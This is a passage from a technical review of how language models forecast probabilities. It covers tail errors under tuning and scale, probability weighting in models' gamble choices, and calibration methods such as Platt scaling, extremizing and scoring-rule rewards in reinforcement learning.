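Larger size and tuning each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them much worse than either did alone, although tuning made no clear difference at 16 steps ahead. These results are good evidence that tuning can damage the tails of a forecast, at least in this model family. They don't show which part of tuning is responsible, because Meta's tuned versions all went through instruction tuning, preference tuning and safety training.

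One possible explanation is that tuning concentrates probability on the most likely continuation, which for a rising series is more growth, and the model then bases each number on the one before. Nobody has tested this. Continuing a list of numbers is also a different task from stating percentiles, so the result may not apply to ordinary forecasts.

### The reversal under yes-or-no scoring

More capable models did better when Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts as answers to yes-or-no questions. For four strategy-game quantities that often decline, they used each model's percentiles to calculate the probability that the outcome would exceed a typical value. The correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.50 by Brier score and −0.51 by CRPS. For measles at 16 weeks, the correlation by Brier score was positive at each of nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile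 of actual outcomes.

The CRPS is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold, so the difference must come from thresholds beyond almost all the outcomes. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance to more than a million cases in a state that will have a few hundred. At each threshold between the outcome and a million, that 10% adds only 0.01 to the Brier score. Over a million thresholds, this adds up to about 10,000 points of CRPS.

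A forecast that gives a 10% chance of a million cases badly overstates the probability of a rare event, and a yes-or-no question reveals this only if someone asks about a million cases. Which score matters more depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to open one extra ward needs the probability of crossing a threshold, while one that orders supplies in proportion to the 90th percentile pays for the full overshoot.

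### Upper percentiles that were too low

In November 2026, Lee and colleagues, the same research group, reported that models set their upper percentiles too low, which sounds like the opposite error. If forecasts are calibrated, at most 25% of outcomes should exceed the 75th percentile. In the strategy game, 55.8% of outcomes exceeded it 150 turns ahead, averaged over 24 models. In the measles data, 82.3% exceeded it at 20 weeks, and at least 60% did even at two weeks. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because they had first looked for a different error, lower quartiles that were too high.

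The models' intervals from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain 90% of outcomes, but in the game they contained between 22% and 77%, depending on the model. Intervals centered too low would produce this result even if their width were right. Most quantities in the game grow strongly after the models make their forecasts. Adding the typical growth from other games to the current value gave an error about a sixth as large as the best model's. The models' yes-or-no forecasts for mid-range events were also too low on average, so the models seem to have underestimated how much would happen in both kinds of forecast.

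An appendix to the May paper shows the same pattern. The outcome fell below the stated 90th percentile in only 61% of cases in the game and 21% for measles, and more capable models came closer to the correct 90%. Raising the upper percentiles therefore improved calibration but worsened the average score. Merrill and colleagues attribute the worse scores to outcomes usually staying well below the raised percentiles. That can't be right for measles, where about four outcomes in five exceeded the 90th percentile. A minority of forecasts that were far too high must have caused most of the worsening.

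### What changed between the two papers

The papers' results on capability in the strategy game conflict. In May, the correlation between capability and accuracy on numerical questions was −0.42 at the longest horizon. In November, it was +0.59, and it was positive at every horizon. Several parts of the design changed between May and November.

| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations of each game | 1 | 1,000 |
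| Longest horizon | 210 turns | 150 turns |
| Quantities | Treasury, territory, population, cities, technologies, score | The same without the treasury, plus counts such as cities captured |
| Models | 28, up to Claude Opus 4.6 | 24, up to Claude Fable |
| Correlation at 150 turns | −0.36 | Positive |

The shorter horizon can't be the whole explanation, since the May correlation was already negative at 150 turns. Removing the treasury questions probably mattered more. A civilization's treasury tends to grow and then collapse, and in 91% of the May games it fell by more than 40% from its peak. Lee and colleagues report that in a June 2026 version of the benchmark, about half of treasury outcomes fell below the stated 10th percentile at the longest horizons. Treasury forecasts were often far too high, while upper percentiles in the game as a whole were too low. When Merrill and colleagues dropped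 the treasury from the four quantities that often decline, the correlation at 210 turns was −0.26, which is not clearly different from zero. Newer models may also have contributed, but nobody has tested them on the old questions.

The broad claim that more capable models make worse numerical forecasts therefore does not hold. The correlation was also positive in the November paper's two other simulations, at 0.82 for the city simulator and 0.75 for a new set of epidemics. Those epidemics should have been easier to forecast than the earlier ones. The prompt gave the transmission rate and explained how the disease spread, and the population was only 5,000, so no sensible forecast could run into the millions.

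The November paper did not repeat the experiment on unlabeled numbers that accelerate and then break, so the narrower finding still stands for them. It also did not recalculate the link between capability and accuracy for measles. The evidence that upper percentiles are too low is stronger because it appears in both papers, but it comes from one game and one disease. Even in the game, it does not hold for every quantity. When models forecast how many wonders (great buildings) the civilizations would complete within 150 turns, only 8% of outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile, compared with the 25% expected from calibrated forecasts.

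## Small probabilities in models' choices between gambles

A model that overstates a rare event in a forecast may have estimated its probability badly. Choice experiments rule this out by giving the probability in the prompt. If the stated chance of a prize is 1% and the model chooses as though it were 5%, the distortion comes from how the model uses the number. Since 2024, researchers have fitted prospect theory's weighting curves to models' choices, and the results range from human-like overweighting of small probabilities to extreme underweighting. Recent reasoning models mostly choose the gamble with the higher expected value (average payoff). However, very few of the experiments use probabilities below 10%.

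### From choices to a weighting curve

One method is to find the model's certainty equivalent (CE), the sure amount that it treats as equal to a gamble. If the gamble pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, then

v(CE) = w(p)·v(x)

where v is the value of money and w is the decision weight. The weight is therefore v(CE)/v(x), an inversion that *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) applies to data from people. Because the result depends on how the model values money, researchers need several gambles to estimate v and w together.

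Another method uses lists of choices between two gambles. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, gave three commercial models lists that economists had earlier used in Vietnam. In every row of one list, option A is a 30% chance of $20 and a 70% chance of $5. Option B is a 10% chance of a large prize and a 90% chance of $2. The large prize rises from $34 in row 1 to $850 in row 14, and the model names the last row in which it would still take A.

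Option A is worth $9.50 on average. Option B is worth $9.30 in row 7, where the prize is $75, and $11 in row 8, where it is $92. A model that maximizes expected value therefore answers 7.

Suppose a respondent chooses A for one more row and switches to B when the prize reaches $110. This could reflect a mild dislike of risk, with value proportional to the amount raised to the power 0.82, and no distortion of probabilities. It could also reflect a power of 0.52 and a γ of 0.69 in Prelec's weighting formula, which turns the 10% chance into 17%. The stronger dislike of risk delays the switch to B, and the overweighting offsets that delay.

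A list with more likely prizes distinguishes between the two explanations. Each row offers a choice between two gambles. The first gives a 90% chance of $20 and a 10% chance of $15. The second gives a 70% chance of a prize that rises from $27 to $65 down the list, and a 30% chance of $2. The respondent with undistorted probabilities switches to the second gamble when the rising prize reaches $29. The respondent with distorted probabilities doesn't switch until it reaches $41, because the curve that raises 10% to 17% also lowers 70% to 61%.

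The answer format has a serious weakness, though, because a habit of picking the middle row can produce a human-like fit. The prompt asks for a whole number from 1 to 13. A respondent who ignored the gambles and answered 7 on both lists would get a γ of about 0.7 and a power of about 0.6, close to the human averages of 0.69 and 0.52 that Jia and colleagues use for comparison.

### The studies of 2024

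Jia and colleagues summarize their results as a general tendency to overweight small probabilities, but one of their three models underweighted them, with a γ above 1.

| | γ | Weight of a 10% chance | Weight of a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.18 | 7% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.88 | 13% | 2.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 15% | 4.1% |
| People | 0.69 | 17% | 5.7% |

The last column is extrapolated, since the lists contain no probability below 10%. The estimates also depended heavily on the prompt. When Jia and colleagues told the models to consider how a person of a certain age, sex and education would decide, GPT-4 Turbo's γ fell to 0.85 and Gemini's rose to 1.22, which switched each model from one kind of distortion to the other.

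*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) measured certainty equivalents by asking models to accept or reject seven sure amounts in place of each gamble. Of the nine models tested, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo switched between accepting and rejecting consistently enough to analyze. Neither distorted probabilities when the gambles involved gains. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo overweighted small probabilities and underweighted large ones more than people do, though its answers about losses were less stable than GPT-4's.

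The result for gains is less impressive because the prompt stated each gamble's expected value. The lists of sure amounts were also coarse. One gamble had a 10% chance of losing $50 and a 90% chance of losing $100, for an expected loss of $95. Its list included sure losses of $82.29 and $100, but nothing in between. A model that followed expected value would accept the first and reject the second. Even if value is proportional to money, those choices are also consistent with treating the 90% chance as anything from 65% to 100%. Fitting one curve to 56 gambles reduces this imprecision but may not remove it.

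*Nonlinear Transformation of Probabilities by Large Language Models*, a preprint on choices between a sure outcome and a simple lottery, found that most models did not show the human inverse-S curve, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. GPT-4 did the opposite, GPT-3.5 was risk-seeking, and Claude 3 had a strong recency bias.

Two studies found that models of the GPT-4 generation gave small probabilities too little weight, while a third found no distortion for gains and the human pattern for losses. Differences in model versions and prompts may explain the disagreement, but a stable human-like trait should have appeared despite them.

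### Reasoning and conversational models

In the best recent comparison, *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same three pairs of gambles, each in a gain version and a loss version.

| Gamble A | Gamble B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
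| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The leading commercial models fell into two groups. The choices of the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated with those of an expected-value maximizer at 0.86 to 1. For the conversational models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. Conversational models often changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the gambles or described gains as losses, while reasoning models seldom did.

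Neither group's choices closely resembled people's. Among the commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5's choices correlated most strongly with people's, at 0.42. People's choices correlated only weakly with expected value (0.14), probably because Ge and colleagues selected pairs of gambles on which people tend to depart from it.

Training for mathematical reasoning seems to explain much of the split. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. Versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B differed in the same way. The Olmo models have checkpoints available from each stage of training, and in these neither preference tuning nor later reinforcement learning had a systematic effect. Ge and colleagues suggest that the difference arises earlier, when developers train the model on example responses.

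Newer models continue the trend. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure number of tokens. Among OpenAI's models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6. An expected-value maximizer that took the sure payment in a tie would score about the same as GPT-5.6. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, as it was more risk-averse and more sensitive to wording. However, all the bets had even odds, so the study can't show how any of these models treats a rare outcome.

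### Identical choices, different curves

Ge and colleagues also fitted the 1992 weighting formula and got a γ of 0.81 for GPT-5.1. Taken literally, this means the model mildly overweights small probabilities, with a 1% chance counting as 2.4%. For Olmo-3-7B-Think, γ was 1.16, which makes a 1% chance count as 0.5%. Yet both sets of fitted values predict a choice of the gamble with the higher expected value in every pair. The curves differ because a wide range of curves fit three pairs of gambles equally well when the fit can also adjust the value of money.

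The human estimate is just as fragile. People's γ was 0.79 in the main analysis but 0.13 under another standard version of prospect theory, which represents loss aversion differently. Ge and colleagues advise readers to rely on broad comparisons instead of exact values. The comparison between reasoning and conversational models is solid, but the fitted curves provide almost no evidence about choices involving a 1% chance.

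*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 54 models on lotteries that included a 1% chance of $10 million and a 1% chance of $1 billion. For the $10 million prize, the sure alternatives run from $10,000 to $120,000, which is a little above the lottery's expected value of $100,000. A model that valued money in proportion to its amount and weighted 1% as 5.5% would value that lottery at $550,000 and choose it over every sure amount. Its choices could therefore reveal overweighting that large but not measure it. A model could also turn down the lottery because it values its first million dollars more than its tenth million, regardless of its decision weights. The study's overall lottery score averages these two lotteries with three others whose chances are between 20% and 80%.

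### Described odds and past outcomes

Ge and colleagues also tested whether models, like people, choose differently when they see past outcomes instead of stated odds. They replaced the odds with 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. The table shows the γ they fitted in each condition.

| | Odds described | History of payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
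| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.74 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Every commercial model's choices agreed less with expected value when the prompt included a history of payoffs. The drop was moderate for reasoning models and large for conversational ones, while people's choices agreed slightly more with expected value when they saw a history. Many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, so prompt length is unlikely to explain the drop.

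The reasoning models' γ moved to almost exactly 1 even though their choices got slightly worse. A likely reason is that the histories contain many different frequencies, which constrain the curve far better than three sets of described odds do. If so, the values near 0.8 for described odds are mostly an artifact of fitting the curve to so few odds. For conversational models, the curves fitted to histories predicted choices poorly, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.58, so their γ values mean little.

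Learning from experience, in which a person picks a gamble, sees the result and picks again, differs somewhat from reading a list of payoffs. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) examines models in repeated choices of this kind. As the title indicates, similar biases can come from different ways of learning. In people, the influence of a rare event falls for about three rounds after it happens, then climbs to a peak 12 to 15 rounds after the event. An average rate of choice would not show this pattern.

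No gamble in Ge's study had an outcome with a probability below 10%. The experiment therefore does not show how a model would treat a possible outcome that never appears in 100 payoffs.

### When words replace the numbers

If a fitted curve describes a lasting trait of a model, it should stay the same when the wording changes but the probabilities do not. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven models with the Vietnamese lists. They asked about each row separately, 256 times, which avoids the problem of the middle answer.

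The fits were unstable even when probabilities were given as numbers. Estimates of γ ranged from 0.58 for Mistral-7B to 3.65 for Qwen2.5-7B, and two of the seven models failed the researchers' criteria for an acceptable fit. GPT-5-Mini passed with a γ of 2.89, which would make a 10% chance count as about 0.14%. That estimate more plausibly reflects something other than how the model weighs probabilities. Wang and colleagues' version of the formula has no separate parameter for how consistently a model chooses, so differences in consistency have to show up in the other parameters.

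They then worked out what each model took 14 expressions of probability to mean, by offering it a choice between a prize with a stated percentage chance and the same prize with, say, a "likely" chance. They defined the meaning of each expression as the percentage at which the model chose each option half the time. Finally, they replaced the numbers in the original lists with the closest pairs of expressions.

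Most models' general attitude to risk changed little, but loss aversion and γ shifted considerably, with γ usually rising. Larger models changed less, but were not fully stable. Some of the shift may come from imperfect matches between expressions and probabilities, since 14 expressions can't reproduce every pair of probabilities. People also rated the least likely expressions at about 10%, so the experiment has no phrase for a 1% chance. Even so, the result is good evidence against treating a γ fitted in one format as a property of the model.

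A model's ranking of two gambles can also depend on whether it is asked to choose between them or to price them. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports an experiment with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 28 pairs of gambles. Each pair had a likely small prize and an unlikely large one. Choices and prices implied different rankings 48% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 31% at the highest. When they differed, the model usually chose the likely small prize but set a higher selling price on the unlikely large one, as people often do. A curve fitted to a model's prices would therefore give small probabilities more weight than one fitted to its choices.

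### Recitation, arithmetic and imitation

These experiments resemble famous ones, and a model's training data may include the originals and people's typical answers. Jia and Wang used published lists, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out memorization. Ge and colleagues changed the numbers, which makes word-for-word recall less likely. A model that copied the well-known human answer would still take the sure 3,500 over an 80% chance of 5,000, but the reasoning models usually followed expected value, though they may have learned from textbooks that this is the correct answer.

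Arithmetic explains the recent results better. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models are more consistent because they are more likely to calculate expected value, and that many treat each scenario as a purely numerical problem. A model that multiplies each payoff by its stated probability gives it a weight equal to that probability, so it shows no distortion as long as the prompt supplies the numbers. Wang and colleagues told GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values and turned off reasoning in the open models. The resulting fits were erratic, which suggests that the models have no reliable weighting curve apart from the arithmetic, though the instruction not to calculate may itself have made some of the fits erratic.

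Imitation of human subjects explains less. Prompts that describe a person moved GPT-4 Turbo towards the human γ but moved Gemini away from it, and none of the models in Ge's study matched people closely. However, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found that prospect theory often predicted models' choices, including those of reasoning models, across a range of scenarios. Payne attributes much of the variation to the language of the scenario. Models may therefore imitate people more when a problem is presented as a story than as a calculation.

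### From choices to forecasts

Stating a forecast involves no payoff, and Cho and Koshiyama found that models handle given odds well when they only have to report them. The overestimates of rare events in the simulated cities are therefore more likely to come from estimating or stating the probability than from a human-like decision weight.

Good performance on gambles is equally weak evidence of good forecasts. A model that maximizes expected value carries any forecasting error into its decision. If it estimates a 1% risk of losing $10,000 at 6%, it will pay up to $600 for protection worth $100. A model with GPT-4 Turbo's γ of 1.18 would treat that 6% as about 3.4% and pay less, so errors in forecasting and weighting can partly cancel.

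Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but more rational answers to questions about beliefs. The finding about preferences seems to conflict with the trend towards choosing by expected value, perhaps because the study used different questions and included older models.

A model's choices between lotteries may not predict its other decisions. Fish and colleagues compared models' lottery choices with their advice on real people's dilemmas, such as whether to change careers. A model's answers to a survey about taking risks predicted how risky its advice was, but its lottery choices did not. To learn whether a model overweights a rare event in practice, researchers need its stated probability and its decision in the same realistic case. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin,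 Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for diagnosis problems, and the same design would work for diseases with a known frequency of 1% or less.

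## Correcting extreme probabilities

Developers can adjust a model's probabilities after it states them, or train it to state better ones. Both approaches improve average scores, but those scores depend mainly on forecasts well away from 0% and 100%. For example, one popular adjustment divides a forecast of 1% by almost 30. If that were a mistake, it would hardly change the usual scores.

### Platt scaling

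Platt scaling multiplies the log odds of a forecast by one constant and may add another:

logit(corrected) = α·logit(stated) + δ

This is the same as raising the odds to the power α and multiplying the result by e^δ. With α = 2 and δ = 0, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 81, so 10% becomes 1.2%. Like the slope and intercept used earlier, α stretches or compresses the forecasts and δ shifts them all. Analysts usually choose the constants that give the best log score on past forecasts with known outcomes.

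If a model's only error were a slope of 0.6 in log odds, an α of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, would correct it exactly. Random error can lower the best α. For the forecaster in the first section with a slope of 0.8 and random error, the best α is about 0.9, compared with the 1.25 that the slope alone would imply. So even if a model overstates rare events on average, as all 24 models did in the simulated cities, its forecasts shouldn't necessarily be moved outwards.

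The best α also depends on how many answers go into a forecast. If that forecaster's random error is independent between runs, averaging the log odds of ten runs cuts the error's variance tenfold, and the best α rises to 1.2. The correction then moves the model's single answers toward 50% but its ten-run averages away from 50%.

### Extremizing an average

Forecasting researchers call it extremizing when they push an average forecast outwards. The usual reason is that each forecaster lacks information that the others have. Suppose k forecasters start from the same prior, with log odds L, and each has one independent piece of evidence. Forecaster i's evidence shifts the log odds by e_i, so that forecaster states L + e_i. Someone with all the evidence would state L plus the sum of the shifts, which equals

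L + k·(average stated log odds − L)

The average should therefore be k times as far from the prior. If all the forecasters have the same evidence, it should not change.

With a prior of 50%, L is zero, so extremizing means multiplying the average log odds by a constant. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) shows in an appendix that this is Platt scaling with δ = 0. It sets the constant to √3, about 1.73, a value taken from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021).

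Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a factor that gives a good guarantee of accuracy when nobody knows how much the forecasters' information overlaps, provided that each extra forecaster adds less than the one before. Their factor approaches √3 as the number of forecasters grows. But they derived it for average forecasts of quantities such as GDP growth, under squared error, and they move the average away from a known prior rather than from 50%.

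For rare events, this difference can reverse the direction of the correction. If 2% of similar events happen and the forecasters' average is 5%, moving the average √3 times as far from the 2% prior raises it to 7.2%, while multiplying its log odds by √3 lowers it to 0.6%.

Neyman and Roughgarden also prove that no fixed factor works well both for forecasters who share all their information and for forecasters who share none. Ten runs of one model have the same training and often find the same news, so they are probably closer to sharing all their information, in which case it is best not to extremize.

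### A gain in the middle of the scale

The AIA Forecaster comes from a research lab at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents separately search the news and make forecasts, a supervising agent investigates their disagreements, and Platt scaling produces the final probability. Alur and colleagues tested the scaling on the plain average of ten forecasts, using ForecastBench questions from July 2024. Multiplying the log odds by √3 lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting the scaling constants to the same question set, leaving out each question in turn, gave 0.1071. Fitting them to a different benchmark gave 0.1104, about half as much improvement.

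They also tried isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of a straight line. It scored 0.1097 when fitted to the same set and 0.1134 when fitted to the other one. It is particularly weak in the tail because, if none of the events with the lowest forecasts happened in the fitting data, it turns all forecasts in that range into exactly 0%.

Alur and colleagues believe that the models hedge towards 50%, probably because of RLHF. But the best multiplier on these questions for human superforecasters, who have had no RLHF, was 1.72, almost the same as √3. Some of the gain may therefore come from the questions, or from the general benefit of extremizing an average.

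The improvement was largest for forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. The table shows the effect of the same multiplier on more extreme forecasts. The last two columns give the expected loss from correcting a forecast that was already right.

| Stated | After multiplying log odds by √3 | Brier score lost | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% | 0.013 | 0.053 |
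| 10% | 2.2% | 0.006 | 0.112 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.002 | 0.090 |
| 1% | 0.035% | 0.00009 | 0.035 |
| 0.1% | 0.0006% | 0.000001 | 0.006 |

If events forecast at 1% happen 1% of the time, changing those forecasts to 0.035% worsens the average Brier score by less than 0.0001. That is about one-seventieth of the average gain that Alur and colleagues measured, so a correction could make this mistake on most of a benchmark's questions and still show an improvement. Under the log score, the mistake is about as bad as forecasting 5% for events that happen 1% of the time.

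By log score, changing a forecast from 1% to 0.035% helps only if these events happen less than about 0.29% of the time. Showing this with 95% confidence would take more than a thousand independent questions forecast at 1%, even if none of the events happened. A gain at 30% can't replace this evidence unless the model's error stays linear in log odds down to the lowest probabilities. If the model's answers level off instead, as in the Bayesian Sampler, the correction may be too weak. With the settings used earlier, the Sampler gives 8.4% for an event with a probability of 0.1%, and multiplying the log odds by √3 lowers that only to 1.6%.

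One of the AIA report's examples of hedging shows the risk of overcorrection. In July 2024, a model gave a 97% chance that César Cielo would still hold the 50-meter freestyle record a month later. From the record's age, it estimated about a 0.13% chance of him losing it in a random week, then allowed for the Paris Olympics and errors on Wikipedia. Cielo kept the record. Scaling by √3 would have cut the 3% chance of a change to 0.24%, less than half of what the weekly rate alone implies for a month, even though that month included an Olympic final.

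### The same constant on newer forecasts

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) later found that the correction made forecasts worse. They applied the √3 multiplier to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026, and the Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They did not report whether a difference this small could be due to chance, but the earlier gain did not reappear.

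The number of runs may explain part of the reversal. The score of 0.1517 is for single forecasts, although one passage in the appendix describes them as ensemble means. Averaging ten runs without any scaling lowered the score to 0.1417. The AIA test had scaled an average of ten runs, which contains less random error and so can be extremized more. The tests also used different models, questions and prompts, and the prompt for GPT-5.1 included a warning that scoring would penalize overconfidence.

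Scaling also made related forecasts less consistent. Forecasts for an event and its opposite should total 100%, but scaling increased the average squared gap from that total by 61%. For instance, if a model gives 60% to both, the multiplier raises each to 67%, so the total goes from 120% to 134%.

Two other results in the paper suggest what might work better. Multiplying every probability by the same constant below 1 lowered the Brier score slightly, to 0.1498, so the forecasts may have leaned towards "yes" rather than towards 50%. Yuan and colleagues achieved a much larger improvement by training a small model to revise the forecasts for a group of related questions together, using the reasoning behind them. This reduced the Brier score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without the reasoning, so most of the improvement came from reconsidering the evidence rather than just adjusting the probabilities.

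### Sources with skewed base rates

A single multiplier and shift may not suit a mixed set of questions. ForecastBench draws on nine sources, and some kinds of question almost always have the same answer. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports that chess players' ratings rose by at least 1% in only 1% of cases, and that swimmers kept their world records in 99%. Tenfold spikes in a database of armed conflict practically never happened.

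Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, searches the web while keeping a running summary of the evidence and a probability. Its correction adds an offset for each source s:

logit(corrected) = α·logit(stated) + δ + δ_s

If a model assigns a probability of 5% to a class of events that happen 1% of the time, an offset of −1.65 corrects it by dividing the odds by 5.2. If the same offset were applied to every source, it would also turn a forecast of 50% into 16%. The fitting procedure adds a penalty equal to the sum of the squared offsets, which keeps them small where there is little data. Without the penalty, a source in which no event had ever happened would get an offset of minus infinity.

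The measured benefits are small. Murphy reports scores as a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score). Without market prices in the prompt, ordinary Platt scaling added 1.48 points to Kimi K2.5's score and the version with offsets added 1.80. With prices, the gains were 0.72 and 0.98 points. Calibration did not clearly improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score. The tests may overstate the gains, because they left out one forecast at a time while other forecasts on the same question could remain in the fitting data.

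The design has two further limits for rare events. The chess ratings and the swimming records both come from Wikipedia, so they share an offset, and lowering the chess forecasts also lowers the swimming forecasts. A separate offset for each question type would avoid this but leave less data for each. The system also restricts submitted forecasts to between 2% and 98%. A later correction can lower the 2%, but it can't distinguish an original forecast of 1% from one of 0.01%, because both were submitted as 2%.

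### Scoring rules as training rewards

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, from stating the wrong probability given the evidence it has. Rescaling methods such as Platt scaling add no information, so they can reduce only the reporting gap, while training can reduce both. The paper's system, AlphaBet, trains GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and make forecasts at several dates before an event resolves. On one benchmark, training cut the Brier score, summed over all possible outcomes, from 0.731 to 0.626, and further tests showed that both gaps narrowed.

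All proper scoring rules reward accurate probabilities, but they differ in how heavily they penalize errors near 0 and 1. If the true probability is q, the expected loss changes with the forecast f at a rate of (f − q)·w(f), where the weight w depends on the rule. For the Brier score w is constant, while for the log score it is 1/(f(1−f)), which grows without limit as f approaches 0 or 1.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski et al., 2026) compared five scoring rules as rewards for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model trained on 7,076 questions about news events and was tested on 965 others. The rules were the Brier, log and spherical scores and two from the beta family. Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight near 50%, while Beta(2,8) concentrates it at lower probabilities. The log scores in the table use natural logarithms, and values closer to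 zero are better.

| Reward | Weight at 1%, relative to 50% | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 25 | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Beta(2,8) | 2.4 | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Brier | 1 | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.4 | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(8,8) | almost 0 | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 |
| None (original model) | – | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 |

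Every reward improved on the original model. Rules with more weight at low probabilities tended to produce better calibration, but each row describes a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions three times each, the log reward averaged better on both the Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and calibration error (0.043 against 0.066), so the Brier reward's narrow lead in the first comparison was probably noise. The log reward's calibration advantage looks more reliable, although its worst run was calibrated no better than a typical run with the Brier reward.

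Beta(2,8) is less suited to rare events than its emphasis on low probabilities suggests, because its weight peaks at 12.5% and falls to zero as the probability approaches zero. At 0.1%, the weight is only a quarter of its value at 50%.

All the trained versions gave low probabilities much more often than the original model. This was a sensible adjustment, because only 27% of the training events and 28.5% of the test events happened. Turtel and colleagues divide the improvement into less bias, less noise and better information, and estimate that reduced bias accounts for about 60% of it for both the log and Brier rewards. Much of what the model learned may be that news questions usually resolve to "no". On questions with a higher base rate, the same shift could make forecasts worse. The published calibration error is too coarse to show whether the new forecasts below 5% are accurate or too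 low.

### Floors and clipping

The log score's infinite penalty would make training unstable, so Turtel and colleagues clip all probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9% before computing rewards. An answer of 0.0001% then earns the same reward as 0.1%, whether or not the event happens. Training therefore gives the model no incentive to distinguish between risks below 0.1% or to avoid stating 0% for them.

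A slightly different limit gives the model a positive reason to state zero. Ye and colleagues consider a log score that applies the floor only to the probability of the outcome that occurred:

score = ln(max(probability given to the outcome, 0.001))

Suppose an event has a true probability d, above zero but below 0.1%. If it happens, the floor applies, and a forecaster who said d and one who said zero both score ln(0.001). If it doesn't happen, the forecaster who said d scores ln(1 − d), which is negative, and the one who said zero scores ln(1), which is zero. The forecaster who said zero therefore does better on average, by −(1 − d)·ln(1 − d), or roughly d.

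The problem also affects probabilities above the floor. For a risk of 0.2%, a forecaster who honestly reports it expects a score of −0.0144, while one who says zero expects −0.0138. Saying zero gives the better expected score for true probabilities up to about 0.27%, or e times the floor. With clipping at both ends, saying zero only ties with saying 0.1%, because a forecaster who says zero also loses a little when the event doesn't happen.

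The Brier score needs no floor, and Ye and colleagues use it for their main experiments. It always favors the true probability, but stating zero for a 0.1% event raises the expected penalty by only one millionth of a point. Developers therefore have to choose between the Brier score, whose incentive is correct but extremely weak, and a score with a floor, whose incentive is strong above the floor but absent or perverse below it.

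Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, a common step in training, can do more harm than either floor. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers each question several times, and training favors the answers that score above the group's average. The standard version applies this division within each group. Ye and colleagues prove that this can change which probability training favors, because it gives less weight to outcomes for which the rewards vary more.

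When a forecast is low, small differences between answers change the reward much more if the event happens than if it doesn't. If the answers cluster closely around a forecast f and the groups are large, the favored odds are approximately the true odds multiplied by the odds of f. A model that correctly says 1% is then pushed towards 0.01%, and the target falls further as the forecasts fall. The small constant that developers add to the standard deviation weakens this effect. Both research teams leave out the division by the standard deviation. Ye and colleagues found that including it worsened the probabilities but hardly affected how often the model's top answer was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the damage.

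### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Many tasks require an answer as well as a probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model gives an answer and its confidence c. The reward is

correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), which equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

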